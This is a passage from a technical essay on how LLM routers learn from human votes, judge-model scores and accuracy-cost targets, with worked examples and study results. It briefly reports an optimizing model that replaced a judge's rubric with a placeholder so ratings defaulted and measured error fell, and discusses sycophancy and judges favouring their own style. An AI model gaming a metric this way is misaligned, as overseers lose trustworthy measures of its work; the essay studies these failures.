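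Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, the accuracy-first version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the default. The participants were discussing opinions, not choosing wrong answers over right ones. The instructions may also have changed the model's warmth, not just its willingness to disagree.

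In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings rose as replies went from critical to neutral or mildly affirming, then fell when replies became openly sycophantic. This fits Naveed and Fain's results. It also suggests a different reading of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which had no neutral reply. People may penalize criticism more than they reward flattery. If so, a router trained on their votes would tend to select models that don't contradict users, but not necessarily the most flattering ones.

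None of these participants compared two models' answers to their own prompt, as Arena's visitors do. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) comes closer, with an analysis of 15,000 human comparisons of answers. The analysis used 24 features, including agreement with the user. Naveed and Fain cite it as evidence that people can favour agreeable answers that are no more truthful. But according to the study, its estimates for the individual agreement features may be unreliable because those features are correlated with each other.

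Votes may also contribute little to making models sycophantic. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models. Before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they were afterwards. A router doesn't train the models in its pool, but it can still expose users to more sycophancy by choosing the more sycophantic ones more often, whatever made them sycophantic.

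### How voters' tastes reach a router

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how a reward model can learn from comparisons that "agreement is good". It can learn this directly because its input includes the answers. A router's training data leaves out the answers, so it learns only which model tends to win on which kind of prompt. If voters favor one model's long, reassuring answers on health questions, the router learns to send health questions to that model.

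A small calculation shows what can follow. Take two new models, unrelated to those in the ibuprofen example. On some kind of question, model A is right 70 percent of the time and model B 85 percent, but voters prefer A's style. Suppose that votes follow this formula:

P(A wins) = σ(a × difference in accuracy + b × difference in style)

The weights a and b measure how strongly accuracy and style affect votes, and both differences are A's value minus B's. With a = 2, b = 1 and a style advantage of 0.5 for A, the sum is 2 × (−0.15) + 1 × 0.5 = 0.2. σ(0.2) is about 0.55, so A wins about 55 percent of votes. If cost doesn't matter, a router that picks the likely winner sends all of these questions to A, and users get 150 fewer correct answers per thousand than they would from B. These numbers are illustrative, not estimated from real votes.

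Collecting more votes would not help, because the router would only become more certain of the 55 percent. Always picking the likely winner also gives all of the traffic to a model with only a narrow lead. Leads at the top can be very narrow. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that reversing 3 carefully chosen votes out of 57,477 changed the first-placed model on an Arena dataset.

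The weight a depends on whether voters can tell which answer is right. They can run code to check it, but usually have to trust an answer about a drug interaction. The table changes only a and keeps the accuracies and the style advantage fixed. Its last two columns remove the style term, as perfect style control would.

| Weight of accuracy, a (illustrative) | A's share of votes | Router picks | A's share without style | Router picks |
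|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: voters can't check at all | 62% | A | 50% | either |
| 2: voters notice some errors | 55% | A | 43% | B |
| 6: voters notice most errors | 40% | B | 29% | B |

A router that scores models separately for each request could therefore learn to choose accurate models for code and pleasing ones for medical advice. It would still do well on benchmarks whose answers can be checked. Prompt-to-Leaderboard matched the best single model on LiveBench, which is consistent with this pattern but doesn't establish it.

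No published study appears to have measured how much sycophancy or factual error a vote-trained router adds to the answers its users receive. Arena released Max with figures for votes, speed and standard benchmarks, but none for sycophancy or factual error. Studies have shown that voters respond to style, and experiments have shown that people often prefer endorsement to criticism. The claim that routers pass these preferences on to users is an inference from how routers are trained.

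### When votes are still a sound target

For many requests, the user's preference is the right thing to maximize. A birthday poem has no single correct version, and the person who asked for it is the best judge of its tone. *Search Arena* (2025), which studies votes on answers that use web search, notes that only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they meant by it. Its experts agreed with users on 68 percent of a sample of votes that excluded ties, compared with 50 percent by chance, so users weren't voting at random. The paper treats the winning answer as the one that suited the user better, not necessarily the correct one.

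This defence is weaker when users want something they can't judge by reading the answer. People who ask whether two drugs are safe together want the truth, but they can only vote on how convincing the answers look. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "honest". They believed they were getting impartial advice, so their ratings don't show that they would knowingly prefer flattery.

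Style control is a partial remedy. A builder could include style terms when fitting a router to votes, then leave them out when the router chooses a model. The voting records already contain the answers needed to measure style, so the router would still need only the request when in use. In the example with a = 2, this would move the traffic from A to B.

The correction covers only the features that someone has measured, and LMSYS measured length and formatting but not agreement. It can also remove real quality if longer answers are longer because they explain more. In *RSI Arena*, style control did not bring the human ratings closer to benchmark results (the correlation was 0.73 without it and 0.72 with it), though with only ten models, this is weak evidence about style control in general. As the first row of the table shows, when voters can't detect errors at all, removing the effect of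 style leaves a tie, because the votes contain no information about accuracy.

Votes do often contain information about correctness. Their correlation with benchmarks was 0.73, which is substantial, and it was 0.77 on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favour clarity, thoroughness, accuracy and conciseness, though the preference for conciseness fits poorly with the success of long answers. The paper attributes this pattern partly to the wide range of models in the data, many of them weak.

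When one model is much better than another, it can win despite a less appealing style. If A were right only 45 percent of the time in the example with a = 2, B would win 57 percent of votes and get the traffic. Accuracy gaps are often smaller when a router chooses among leading models, so style can more easily outweigh them. Arena's audit of factual claims suggests that this is a practical concern, since it found that models with more votes were only slightly more accurate. Votes are least reliable for questions like the one about ibuprofen, where several strong models give plausible answers and the person asking can't tell which is wrong.

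## Routers trained on scores from judge models

A router that chooses among several models learns most when every model's answer to every training prompt has a score. Feng and colleagues describe such a complete record as necessary for building a router's labels. Human votes rarely provide one because each vote compares only two models. Automatic scoring does, and cheaply. Ong and colleagues paid about $700 for 120,000 judged comparisons. When a new model comes out, a builder can run it on the old prompts and score its answers without waiting for people to vote.

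The scorer is usually a judge model or a reward model. The router learns to predict the score each model would get, so the scorer's biases and errors become part of the routing target.

### Two early designs: Hybrid LLM and Zooter

In *Hybrid LLM*, Ding, Mallick and colleagues (2024) built a router for one small and one large model. They considered having GPT models rank the answers. Such rankings agree well with human judgment, but they were expensive and don't show how much better one answer is than another. They chose BARTScore instead, which uses a small language model, BART, to measure how probable one text is given another, such as a reference answer.

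For each request x, they subtracted the large model's score from the small model's:

H(x) = q(S(x)) − q(L(x))

Here S(x) and L(x) are the two answers and q is BARTScore. The simplest label is 1 if H(x) is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Since a model's answers vary from run to run, a second version of the label is the probability that the small model does at least as well, estimated from ten sampled answers from each model. The router learned to predict the label and sent a request to the small model when the prediction exceeded a threshold.

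Both labels worked poorly when the two models differed greatly in quality. With an 800-million-parameter FLAN-T5 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the estimated probability that the small model's answer was at least as good was zero for almost 90 percent of requests, and the routers barely beat random choice. Ding and colleagues therefore relaxed the label to count the small model's answer as good enough if H(x), its score minus the large model's, was at least −t. If the small model scores −3.1 and the large one −2.8, H is −0.3, so the label is 0 when t is 0 and 1 when t is 0.5. With 40 percent of requests going to the small model, the relaxed label reduced the drop in BARTScore from 13.8 to 10.3 percent.

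They chose the t that spread the labels as far apart as possible, because varied labels are easier to learn from. This choice determined which requests the router treated as easy, even though it was not based on how much quality users would accept losing.

Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Routing to the Expert*, used a reward model to build Zooter, a router for six open models of equal size. They ran all six on 47,986 instructions, scored every answer with a reward model called QwenRM, and turned each set of six rewards r into shares that add up to one:

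share of model i = e^(rᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(rⱼ)

With three models and rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the shares would be 67, 24 and 9 percent. A router with 86 million parameters learned to predict the shares from the instruction alone. It then sent each new request to the model with the largest predicted share.

Rewards for single answers are noisy, so Lu and colleagues also tagged each instruction by type and blended its rewards with the average for its tag:

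r* = β · r + (1 − β) · r_tag

The setting β = 0.3 had the best average rank over 26 test sets, at 1.97 (lower is better). Using only tag averages gave 2.06, and using only individual rewards gave 2.34. The reward model's scores were evidently a better measure of how well a model does on a type of task than of the quality of a single answer.

Zooter did well on open-ended tests that GPT-4 graded. On MT-Bench it scored 7.11, compared with 6.72 for Llama-2-Chat, which the paper treats as the best single model. It did badly on tests with checkable answers. Its average on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval (a programming test) was 34.2, while WizardLM, a model in its own pool, scored 44.2. Choosing whichever of the six answers QwenRM scored highest gave an average of only 38.6, so even a router that perfectly copied QwenRM's choices would have scored below WizardLM. WizardLM also had a slightly better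 average rank than Zooter over all 26 test sets (1.83 against 1.94), although Zooter came first on more of them.

### Label recipes from 2025 and 2026

*MultiTurnRoute* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) built a router that picks a model at each turn of a conversation. The data came from 40,000 English conversations in two public collections, with about 160,000 turns. Five Qwen3 models answered every turn, all with the same recorded conversation as context, which produced about 800,000 answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 graded each answer separately from 1 to 10, and the router learned to predict all five grades. Grading answers separately takes five judgments per turn, while comparing every pair would take ten.

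To choose the judge, Xue and colleagues had people rate 500 answers, three times each, and compared the scores from four candidate judges with the average human ratings. DeepSeek-V3.1's scores had the highest correlation, 0.84. Having people rate every answer three times would have taken 2.4 million ratings instead of 1,500.

The judge's correlation of 0.84 with people is high, but easy cases may account for part of it. The models in the pool range from 0.6 to 80 billion parameters, and a judge can correlate well with people by separating bad answers from good ones, even if it often ranks two good answers in the wrong order. A router needs the judge to rank good answers correctly when the leading models are close in quality. The same judge also graded the final test. The paper reports that the router's advantage held under judges from other model families, so an error specific to DeepSeek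 is unlikely to explain it, but an error shared by all the judges still could.

Amazon's Bedrock, a service that provides access to many models, uses a router trained on rewards. *IPR* (Feng, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data. Every model in a family, such as Claude, answered each of about 1.5 million prompts, and a reward model from the Skywork series scored the answers. The user sets a tolerance τ between 0 and 1, and the router picks the cheapest model whose predicted reward is at least (1 − τ) times the highest prediction. If the predictions are 0.80 for an expensive model and 0.70 for a cheap one, a tolerance of 0.10 sets the minimum at 0.72, so the router picks the expensive model. A tolerance of 0.15 lowers the minimum to 0.68, so it picks the cheap one.

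The Amazon team preferred a reward model partly because it scored neighbouring models 0.1 to 0.2 apart, whereas judge models gave them similar scores. Wide gaps are easier to learn, but their size also determines how often the router chooses the expensive model. In the team's human evaluation, average satisfaction was 0.82 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.87 for the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 53 percent of comparisons between Haiku and Sonnet were ties. The satisfaction and reward scales differ, so these figures don't prove that the reward model overstates the gaps. If it does, the router will send requests to the expensive model even when people would have been satisfied with Haiku's response. The reported saving of 43.9 percent at equal quality would not reveal this, because the team measured quality with the same reward model.

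### Which models gain from a judge's errors

A judge's error that lowers every model's score by the same amount doesn't change which model has the highest predicted quality minus cost. An error that favours some models over others shifts traffic toward those models.

**Length.** In the ibuprofen example, model C led model B by 0.65 to 0.60 after cost was subtracted from the invented judge scores. If the judge favors length and gives B's long, neatly arranged answer a bonus of 0.10, B wins by 0.70 to 0.65. A wordy model writes long answers on many topics, so a router trained on this judge's scores would send it more traffic for many kinds of request. Builders sometimes encourage this bias unintentionally. For example, the grading instructions in *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (2026) tell the judge to consider "depth" and "level of detail"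 alongside accuracy.

When a judge compares two answers side by side, their order can affect which one it picks. Suppose the strong model should win 70 percent of comparisons, but in one case out of five the judge picks the first answer regardless of quality. The strong model then wins 76 percent if its answer always comes first and 56 percent if it always comes second. A router that chooses the strong model when its expected win rate is at least 60 percent would send these requests to the strong model in the first case and the weak one in the second. Random ordering gives 66 percent, which removes the advantage of being placed first but still understates the strong model's lead. Grading each answer separately, as Xue and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

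*Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* uses GPT-5 both as the large model in the pool and as the judge of open-ended answers. The judge isn't told which model wrote an answer, but the writing style is still visible. If GPT-5 gives higher scores to answers in its own style, the labels will favour escalation, and routers trained on them will send more queries to GPT-5. The study doesn't measure this bias.

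Other errors can outweigh any bias a judge has toward models from its own family. In the study by Garg and Sagtani, a Gemma judge gave full marks to 65.5 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's answers on MMLU, but only 58.3 percent of those from the much larger Gemma 4 31B. According to the answer key, the Gemma model answered 82.1 percent of the questions correctly. A router trained on the judge's marks would send general knowledge questions to Llama. The paper gives no answer-key score for Llama, so the size of the mistake is unknown.

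A judge that doesn't know the right answer must rely on how convincing an answer looks, so a router trained on its scores sends more queries to models that write confident, expert-sounding prose. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports that judges of code gave too much credit for clean structure and descriptive comments and too little weight to defects that appear only when the program runs. A router trained on such scores would favour models that write tidy but faulty code.

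### Judge scores compared with an answer key

Garg and Sagtani measured the last of these errors on multiple-choice questions. Their judge graded each answer 0, 1 or 2, and they labeled each request with the cheapest model whose answer got a 2. The table compares the percentage of answers that got a 2 with the percentage that gave the correct option.

| Model | MMLU, judge | MMLU, answer key | MedQA, judge | MedQA, answer key |
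|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B (smallest) | 42.4 | 53.2 | 38.1 | 42.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 47.3 | 62.1 | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 54.5 | 77.0 | 84.4 | 78.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B (largest) | 58.3 | 82.1 | 88.8 | 83.3 |

On MMLU, the judge scored every model too low, by 24 points for the largest and only 11 for the smallest. On MedQA, it scored the two small models too low and the two large ones too high.

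The answer-key figures are also flawed because they leave out answers from which the grading program couldn't extract an option. On MMLU, that was 12.4 percent of the smallest model's answers and 5.4 percent of the largest's. If all such answers are counted as wrong, the gap between the two models is about 31 points on MMLU and 42 on MedQA. The judge's scores gave gaps of 16 and 51, so they still understate the gap on MMLU and overstate it on MedQA.

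A 256-token limit cut off most of the MMLU answers, and a 512-token limit cut off 57 percent of the MedQA answers. Such limits favor a model that states its choice before explaining it over one that reasons first, even if both know the answer. They may also hurt cheap models more, since the smallest Gemma wrote at least 50 percent more tokens than the largest on programming tasks. Garg and Sagtani recommend a limit that cuts off fewer than 5 percent of answers.

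One study estimates that flawed evaluation lowers router performance by 13 to 17 percentage points on knowledge questions. But the routers in the study were trained only on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with no answer key, so their training labels did not include the errors on MMLU and MedQA. The study shows that the labels are wrong, but not how much a router would improve if it were trained on corrected ones.

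### When an optimizer learns from a biased judge

Direct evidence on how a judge's errors spread comes from training language models with the judge's verdict as the reward. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". They varied who or what graded the answers across 814 training runs.

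One training set of 750 questions included twelve about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the Llama model answered correctly. A strict judge model rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the Llama model refused to name 98 percent of the 187 other former-state capitals it had known, though it could still give most of them when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". In another test, the researchers set the verdicts on only those twelve answers by hand, and the refusal rate was 5 percent when they accepted all twelve and 90 percent when they rejected them all.

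Judges' mistakes about individual answers hardly carried over to new questions. On training questions, judges rewarded their own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points. Judges' preferences about form did carry over. In all eight runs, judges that rewarded long answers produced students that wrote long answers to new questions. Longer answers were not always worse. One judge's student, for example, wrote answers twice as long and correctly answered a third of the questions it used to get wrong.

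A router can only choose among existing models, so it can't learn to refuse questions or write longer answers. It learns from the request alone, so the labels mainly teach it how each model scores on different kinds of request. If a judge keeps marking down one model's correct answers on a topic, a router can learn to avoid that model for the whole topic. This sort of error spread in the experiments by Yue and Vance. Fitting a router to scores differs from training a model by reward, however, so it is uncertain whether a dozen labels would be enough.

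A judge that scores every model too low on a topic causes a different problem. Suppose a cheap model is right 50 percent of the time and an expensive one 90 percent, at 1 and 10 cents per answer. If λ is 0.02 for each cent of cost, the true gain of 0.40 from using the expensive model exceeds the added cost penalty of 0.18. If the judge accepts only one in ten correct answers and no wrong ones, the scores fall to 0.05 and 0.09. The gain is then only 0.04, so the router picks the cheap model, even though the judge treated both models alike.

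Wahi's report covers optimizers with more freedom than a router. In one case, a language model was rewriting a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings, and it replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The software could no longer read the judge's replies, so it recorded a default rating of 3 out of 5. This lowered the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system kept the broken instructions. A router can't create such a fault, but it can learn to exploit one already in its labels. If unreadable grades are replaced with a default in the middle of the scale, a weak model whose answers often lead to unreadable grades will get inflated scores on hard requests, where a proper grade would have been low.

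### Panels, reference answers and human checks

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Yue and Vance used a majority vote of five judges, with the panel as strict as the single judge, and the trained models still refused to answer 85 and 95 percent of the questions about capitals of former states that they had known. Of the correct answers that one judge rejected, 76 to 88 percent were also rejected by at least two of three other judges. A panel of judges from different model families might do more to reduce the bias of judges toward their own family, because its members would not share the same bias.

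Showing the judge a reference answer worked better. Yue and Vance tested the trained models on a set of factual questions, using a scale on which always being right earned 100 and always abstaining earned 50. With the same judge at its default strictness, adding a reference raised the Llama model's score from 81.7 to 85.9 and the Qwen model's from 65.5 to 72.6. Neither model refused the questions about the capitals of former states. These models were not routers, but a reference corrects the judge's verdicts, and a router's labels consist of such verdicts, so references may help routers too.

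Attempts to correct the scores without references have had mixed results. Zooter averaged scores by tag, which reduced random noise, but averaging would not remove a consistent bonus for long answers. Wahi spent six rounds rewriting a judge's rubric and found that agreement with the reference ratings stopped improving. The only reliable gain came from fixing the order in which the judge wrote its output. That evidence is limited because people scored only 15 of the 54 code collections, and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the rest.

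Router builders also compare their scorers with human annotators. The Amazon team found that its reward model agreed with human annotators' rankings of models 85 percent of the time, more often than judge models did. Like Arena's audit, this check compares models overall, not their answers to a given request. The team's separate human evaluation of 895 prompts left out coding because the annotators lacked the expertise to assess it. Such human checks can therefore miss the technical questions on which a judge model is most likely to score answers wrongly.

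Garg and Sagtani recommend taking labels from an answer key where one exists and reporting how often the judge disagrees with it. Most chatbot requests have no answer key. For the ibuprofen question, a builder would need a pharmacist to write the reference answer, and hiring experts to do this for many thousands of prompts would bring back much of the expense that judge models were meant to avoid.

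## Routers trained to trade correct answers against cost

When a question has an answer key, or a coding task has tests, a builder can record whether each model answered correctly and how much the answer cost, then train a router to predict both. In the decision rule, q̂ᵢ(x) is then the predicted probability that model i answers correctly, and the routing target is the number of correct answers minus λ times the money spent. A wrong answer gets no credit under this target, however appealing it is. Every correct answer counts the same, whether the question is trivia or concerns drug safety, and this affects which questions the strong model gets.

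### CARROT predicts correctness and answer length

*CARROT* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) trained a router on 13 models' answers to about 44,000 prompts, which cover mathematics, science, reasoning, questions about documents and general instructions. Llama 3.1 70B marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer, instead of rating how good it seemed. The labels are noisier for the general instructions, which GPT-4 generated and which make up about 44 percent of the prompts, because a match is harder to define there than in mathematics. Llama 3.1 70B is also one of the 13 models, so it judged its own answers.

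For each request, CARROT predicts every model's probability of a correct answer and the number of tokens it will read and write. One version takes these predictions from the most similar training prompts, and another uses a small language model. A price table then turns the tokens into money:

ĉᵢ(x) = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

List prices alone would not be enough, because one open-ended answer may be many times longer than another. CARROT picks the model with the lowest value of

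μ × (probability of a wrong answer) + (1 − μ) × (predicted cost)

The operator chooses the weight μ, between 0 and 1. The resulting decision rule is equivalent to the usual one with λ = (1 − μ)/μ.

In the price table that Somerstep and colleagues used, GPT-4o costs $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and GPT-4o-mini costs $0.15 and $0.60. Suppose a request has 200 tokens and either model would write 600. GPT-4o then costs 0.65 cents and GPT-4o-mini about 0.04. If GPT-4o is 10 percentage points more likely to be right and λ sets a penalty of 0.3 for each cent of cost, the extra 0.61 cents adds a penalty of 0.18. This outweighs the gain of 0.10, so the request goes to GPT-4o-mini. If either model would write only 100 tokens, the extra cost falls to 0.14 cents and the penalty to 0.04, so the request goes to GPT-4o for the same gain in accuracy.

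On these prompts, CARROT matched or beat GPT-4o on each main benchmark at 30 percent of the cost. On RouterBench, an older collection, CARROT did not clearly beat GPT-4 but came close to GPT-4's accuracy at half the cost. Researchers often use the same kind of target to compare routers, as *The Routing Plateau* (2026) does for 21 routing methods.

### The trade-off as a reward

CARROT needs every model's answer to every training prompt. Reinforcement learning instead lets a router make its own choices, scores the results, and makes high-scoring choices more likely. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *xRouter*, used this method to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, as a router with 12 other models in its pool. Each attempt earns

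R = S × (K − λC)

The reward is S(K − λC), where S is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, K is a fixed bonus, C is the total cost of the calls, and λ sets how heavily cost is penalized. If K is 1, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.95 when the cost penalty λC is 0.05, and 0.50 when the penalty is 0.50. A wrong answer gets 0 regardless of its cost.

xRouter can do more than forward a request. It can answer by itself, call other models and write an answer from their replies, or pass on one reply unchanged. It has up to three turns in which to do this.

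Because xRouter multiplies its reward by success, a failed attempt is not penalized for its cost, which can make an expensive model the better choice even when it will probably fail. Suppose a cheap model answers a very hard question correctly 2 percent of the time and an expensive one 12 percent, with cost penalties of 0.05 and 0.50. The expected xRouter reward is 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019 for the cheap model and 0.12 × 0.50 = 0.06 for the expensive one, so xRouter's reward favors the expensive model. The ordinary rule subtracts the penalty from the probability of success, which gives scores of −0.03 and −0.38 and favors the cheap model. *Response-Informed Value Estimation for Cost-Aware Multi-Turn LLM Routing* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the ordinary form for tasks with several turns, subtracting the cost of every call even if the task fails. That form is closer to the actual bill for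 an operator who pays for failures as well as successes.

xRouter learned to answer some requests directly and others after consulting other models. On some benchmarks it called as many as seven different models, while two untrained Qwen routers sent more than three quarters of their calls to GPT-5. But it developed none of the more elaborate behaviours that Qian and colleagues had hoped for, such as switching models after seeing an intermediate result, working on parts of a problem in parallel, or having several models refine an answer in turn. Instead, it analysed the request, picked a model and formatted the reply, rarely passing on another model's answer unchanged.

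They blame weak exploration. Once simple strategies work fairly well, the router seldom tries complicated ones long enough to learn their benefits. Their own settings may also have contributed, since they report disabling simultaneous calls and chains of calls to control cost and delay. A later experiment supports the exploration explanation. In *RouteWeaver*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also reward low cost only when the answer is correct. Their router can call one model, call several in sequence, or organize them into a team. It learned to use different approaches for different tasks when they first forced it to practise each one, but without that practice it ended up making a single call every time.

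Spending was also harder to control through the cost weight, λ, than in CARROT. In CARROT, with fixed predictions, raising λ can never increase average spending. In xRouter, λ is part of the reward, so each value requires a new training run, which may produce a different strategy. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, raising λ from 1 to 2 increased the cost per question from 1.05 to 1.54 cents and left accuracy at 77 percent. Raising it to 3 reduced the cost to 0.86 cents, but accuracy fell to 50 percent. The AIME has only 30 problems, so some of these differences are probably noise.

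xRouter's savings depend heavily on the comparison. On Olympiad Bench, another mathematics test, the version with λ = 2 got 83 percent right, and GPT-5 in the same routing role got 84 percent at nine times the cost. GPT-5-nano, a much cheaper model with no training as a router, got 82 percent at little more than half of xRouter's cost. Across the eight benchmarks in that comparison, xRouter averaged 1.5 percentage points more than GPT-5-nano and cost 1.8 times as much. Choosing a good cheap model achieved most of what the training did.

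### Six commercial routers against a random choice

*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, the October 2026 study in which Wang and colleagues compared commercial routers with random choice, is the most extensive test of this kind of target. The researchers work at Fastino Labs, which offers Pioneer, a platform for fine-tuning and running small language models. The company has a commercial interest in the result because small models are another way to reduce spending on large ones.

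The study covers six routers in 14 settings. Its 800 test questions come from 17 benchmarks and fall into eight equal categories, including coding, mathematics, office work and Humanity's Last Exam. Nearly all have checkable answers. For each question, Wang and colleagues recorded which model each router chose, then generated and graded that model's answer themselves, so that the same prices and grading applied to every router. They also collected answers from 26 models to measure how hard each question was.

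The random router chooses between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5. None of the 14 settings beat it at the same average cost. The table shows each router's closest setting, with the difference in percentage points and its 95 percent margin of error.

| Router and setting | Cost per 1,000 questions | Correct | Difference from random router | Models used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM Semantic Router | $68.97 | 80.9% | −1.0 ± 1.8 | 6 |
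| Nadir, two models | $119.87 | 81.1% | −1.4 ± 1.1 | 2 |
| OpenRouter beta, highest cost band | $56.62 | 79.8% | −2.0 ± 1.9 | 10 |
| Microsoft Azure, quality | $52.09 | 79.3% | −2.2 ± 1.9 | 10 |
| Not Diamond, quality | $27.41 | 77.2% | −4.1 ± 2.2 | 5 |
| Orca, adaptive | $29.23 | 71.0% | −10.5 ± 2.8 | 96 |

Only the vLLM router was within the margin of error, and it had the advantage of learning from the study's own training questions.

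The random router did well largely because of Gemini 3.7 Flash, which costs 96 percent less than Opus 5 and gets only 1.6 percentage points fewer answers right, so using it for everything would score about 81 percent. Google had released it less than two weeks before the test, and some routers did not yet offer it. For those routers, Wang and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison with a random choice between two slightly older GPT-5.6 models. Five of the 14 settings were then within the margin of error of the random choice, and the other nine still did worse.

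The study identifies four patterns behind these results: difficulty blindness, length reversal, semantic matching and roster suboptimality. Roster suboptimality means a badly chosen pool of models. Many routers spread requests over models that cost more than an equally accurate alternative, or are less accurate at the same price. Orca used 96 different models. Even with perfect knowledge of each question's difficulty, the best pair of models came within 1 percentage point of the best pool of any size. Wang and colleagues think the pool is the more likely cause when a router does worse than random choice. They attribute the other three patterns to the training target.

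But not all the products have that target. OpenRouter's router picks models that its users have recently chosen for similar tasks, and vLLM's maximizes accuracy without regard to cost. The argument about the target therefore depends more on a calculation of what a router gains by escalating different questions than on these products' scores.

### Difficulty blindness

The calculation uses the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing. Like the Bradley–Terry model, it makes a prediction from the difference between two scores, here a model's ability θ and a question's difficulty d:

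P(correct) = σ(θ − d), with σ as before

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance. If the strong model has ability θ₁ and the weak model has ability θ₂, the expected gain from escalation is

σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d)

The table works this out for abilities of 2 and 0.

| Difficulty d | Weak model correct | Strong model correct | Gain from escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
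| −2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 2.5 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Escalating a question to the strong model raises the chance of a correct answer most when its difficulty is halfway between the two models' abilities, at (θ₁ + θ₂)/2. The gain approaches zero as questions get easier or harder, because the weak model would have answered the easy ones correctly anyway and the strong model usually fails on the very hard ones too. If escalation always costs the same, escalating a question of difficulty 4 is no more worthwhile than escalating one of difficulty −2. A router with a limited budget should therefore escalate questions in the middle of the range and leave the hardest ones to the weak model.

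Wang and colleagues checked this with answers from Opus 5 and gpt-oss-20b, a much weaker model. They sorted the questions by difficulty, measured as the share of the 26 models that failed each one, and escalated one fifth of them at a time. Escalating the second-hardest fifth produced 6.3 ± 3.0 percentage points more correct answers than escalating the hardest fifth. They found the same pattern in other routing datasets, although the difference was not significant in RouterBench.

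They then measured how closely the commercial routers' choices followed question difficulty, using a statistic called gamma. It compares every pair of questions that differ in both difficulty and the capability of the chosen model. A gamma of 1 means the harder question always went to the more capable model, and 0 means there was no tendency either way. The highest gamma for any commercial setting was 0.18.

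A low gamma could come from a router that concentrates on medium-difficulty questions by design, or from one that can't distinguish hard questions from easy ones. Difficulty is hard to predict, and the best predictor in the study reached a gamma of only 0.39 within individual benchmarks, and 0.28 when it had seen no training questions from the same category. Ten times as much training data didn't improve the second figure. So although the Rasch calculation shows that this target gives routers little reward for escalating the hardest questions, it doesn't show that the target explains what these products do.

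The xRouter reward, by contrast, gives a router more reason to escalate as questions get harder. If costs are fixed, escalating earns a higher expected reward when the strong model's chance of success is a large enough multiple of the weak model's. In the table, that ratio rises from 2.7 at difficulty 1 to 6.6 at difficulty 4, although the router will have few successes to learn from on hard questions. Difficulty blindness therefore results from subtracting cost from accuracy, and combining them differently can avoid it.

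### Length reversal

The calculation so far has assumed that every escalation costs the same. In practice, the strong model charges by the token, so a router with a fixed budget gets the most correct answers by ranking questions by

(gain in probability of a correct answer) / (extra cost of escalation)

Suppose the strong model costs 2.5 cents more per thousand output tokens. Escalating a hard question that needs 10,000 tokens costs an extra 25 cents and raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.30. Escalating an easier question that needs 500 tokens costs an extra 1.25 cents and raises the chance by 0.10. Spending 25 cents to escalate 20 of these easier questions would therefore gain an expected two correct answers instead of 0.30.

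A router can also lose most of its savings when the requests it escalates get long answers. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) considers a router that escalates 2 percent of requests to a model with 25 times the price per token. If all answers are the same length, routing makes the service 17 times cheaper than sending every request to the expensive model. If the escalated requests use 100 times as many tokens as the others, routing makes it only 1.5 times cheaper.

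Harder questions tend to need longer answers (gamma = 0.52 in the study by Wang and colleagues). A router that sent harder questions to expensive models would therefore use those models more often for long answers. In five of the 14 commercial settings, the routers used them significantly less often for long answers.

Wang and colleagues show that this reversal can score well. Again using gpt-oss-20b and Opus 5, they escalated the fifth of questions with the shortest answers. The combination got 59.5 percent right at $1.03 per thousand questions. Escalating the hardest fifth got only 1.6 percentage points more right and cost about 65 times as much. Escalating the fifth with the second-longest answers was more accurate than escalating the hardest fifth and cost 46 percent as much.

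The term "accuracy hacking" describes a router raising its score by using the strong model wherever it is cheapest. CARROT has been singled out as a design that encourages this, because it predicts answer length and penalizes long answers from expensive models. The name is a little unfair, since the extra correct answers and the savings are real. The behavior is a hack only if the operator wanted the strong model to handle difficult work and used accuracy and cost as a proxy for that.

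Together, the two effects can make routing by difficulty worse than routing at random. The study includes a hypothetical router that is given the difficulty of every question and sends the hardest ones to Opus 5 first, leaving the rest to gpt-oss-20b. At $40 per thousand questions, its accuracy was 6.4 percentage points lower than that of a random choice between the two models. It spent its budget on long answers to questions that Opus 5 often got wrong too.

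### Semantic matching

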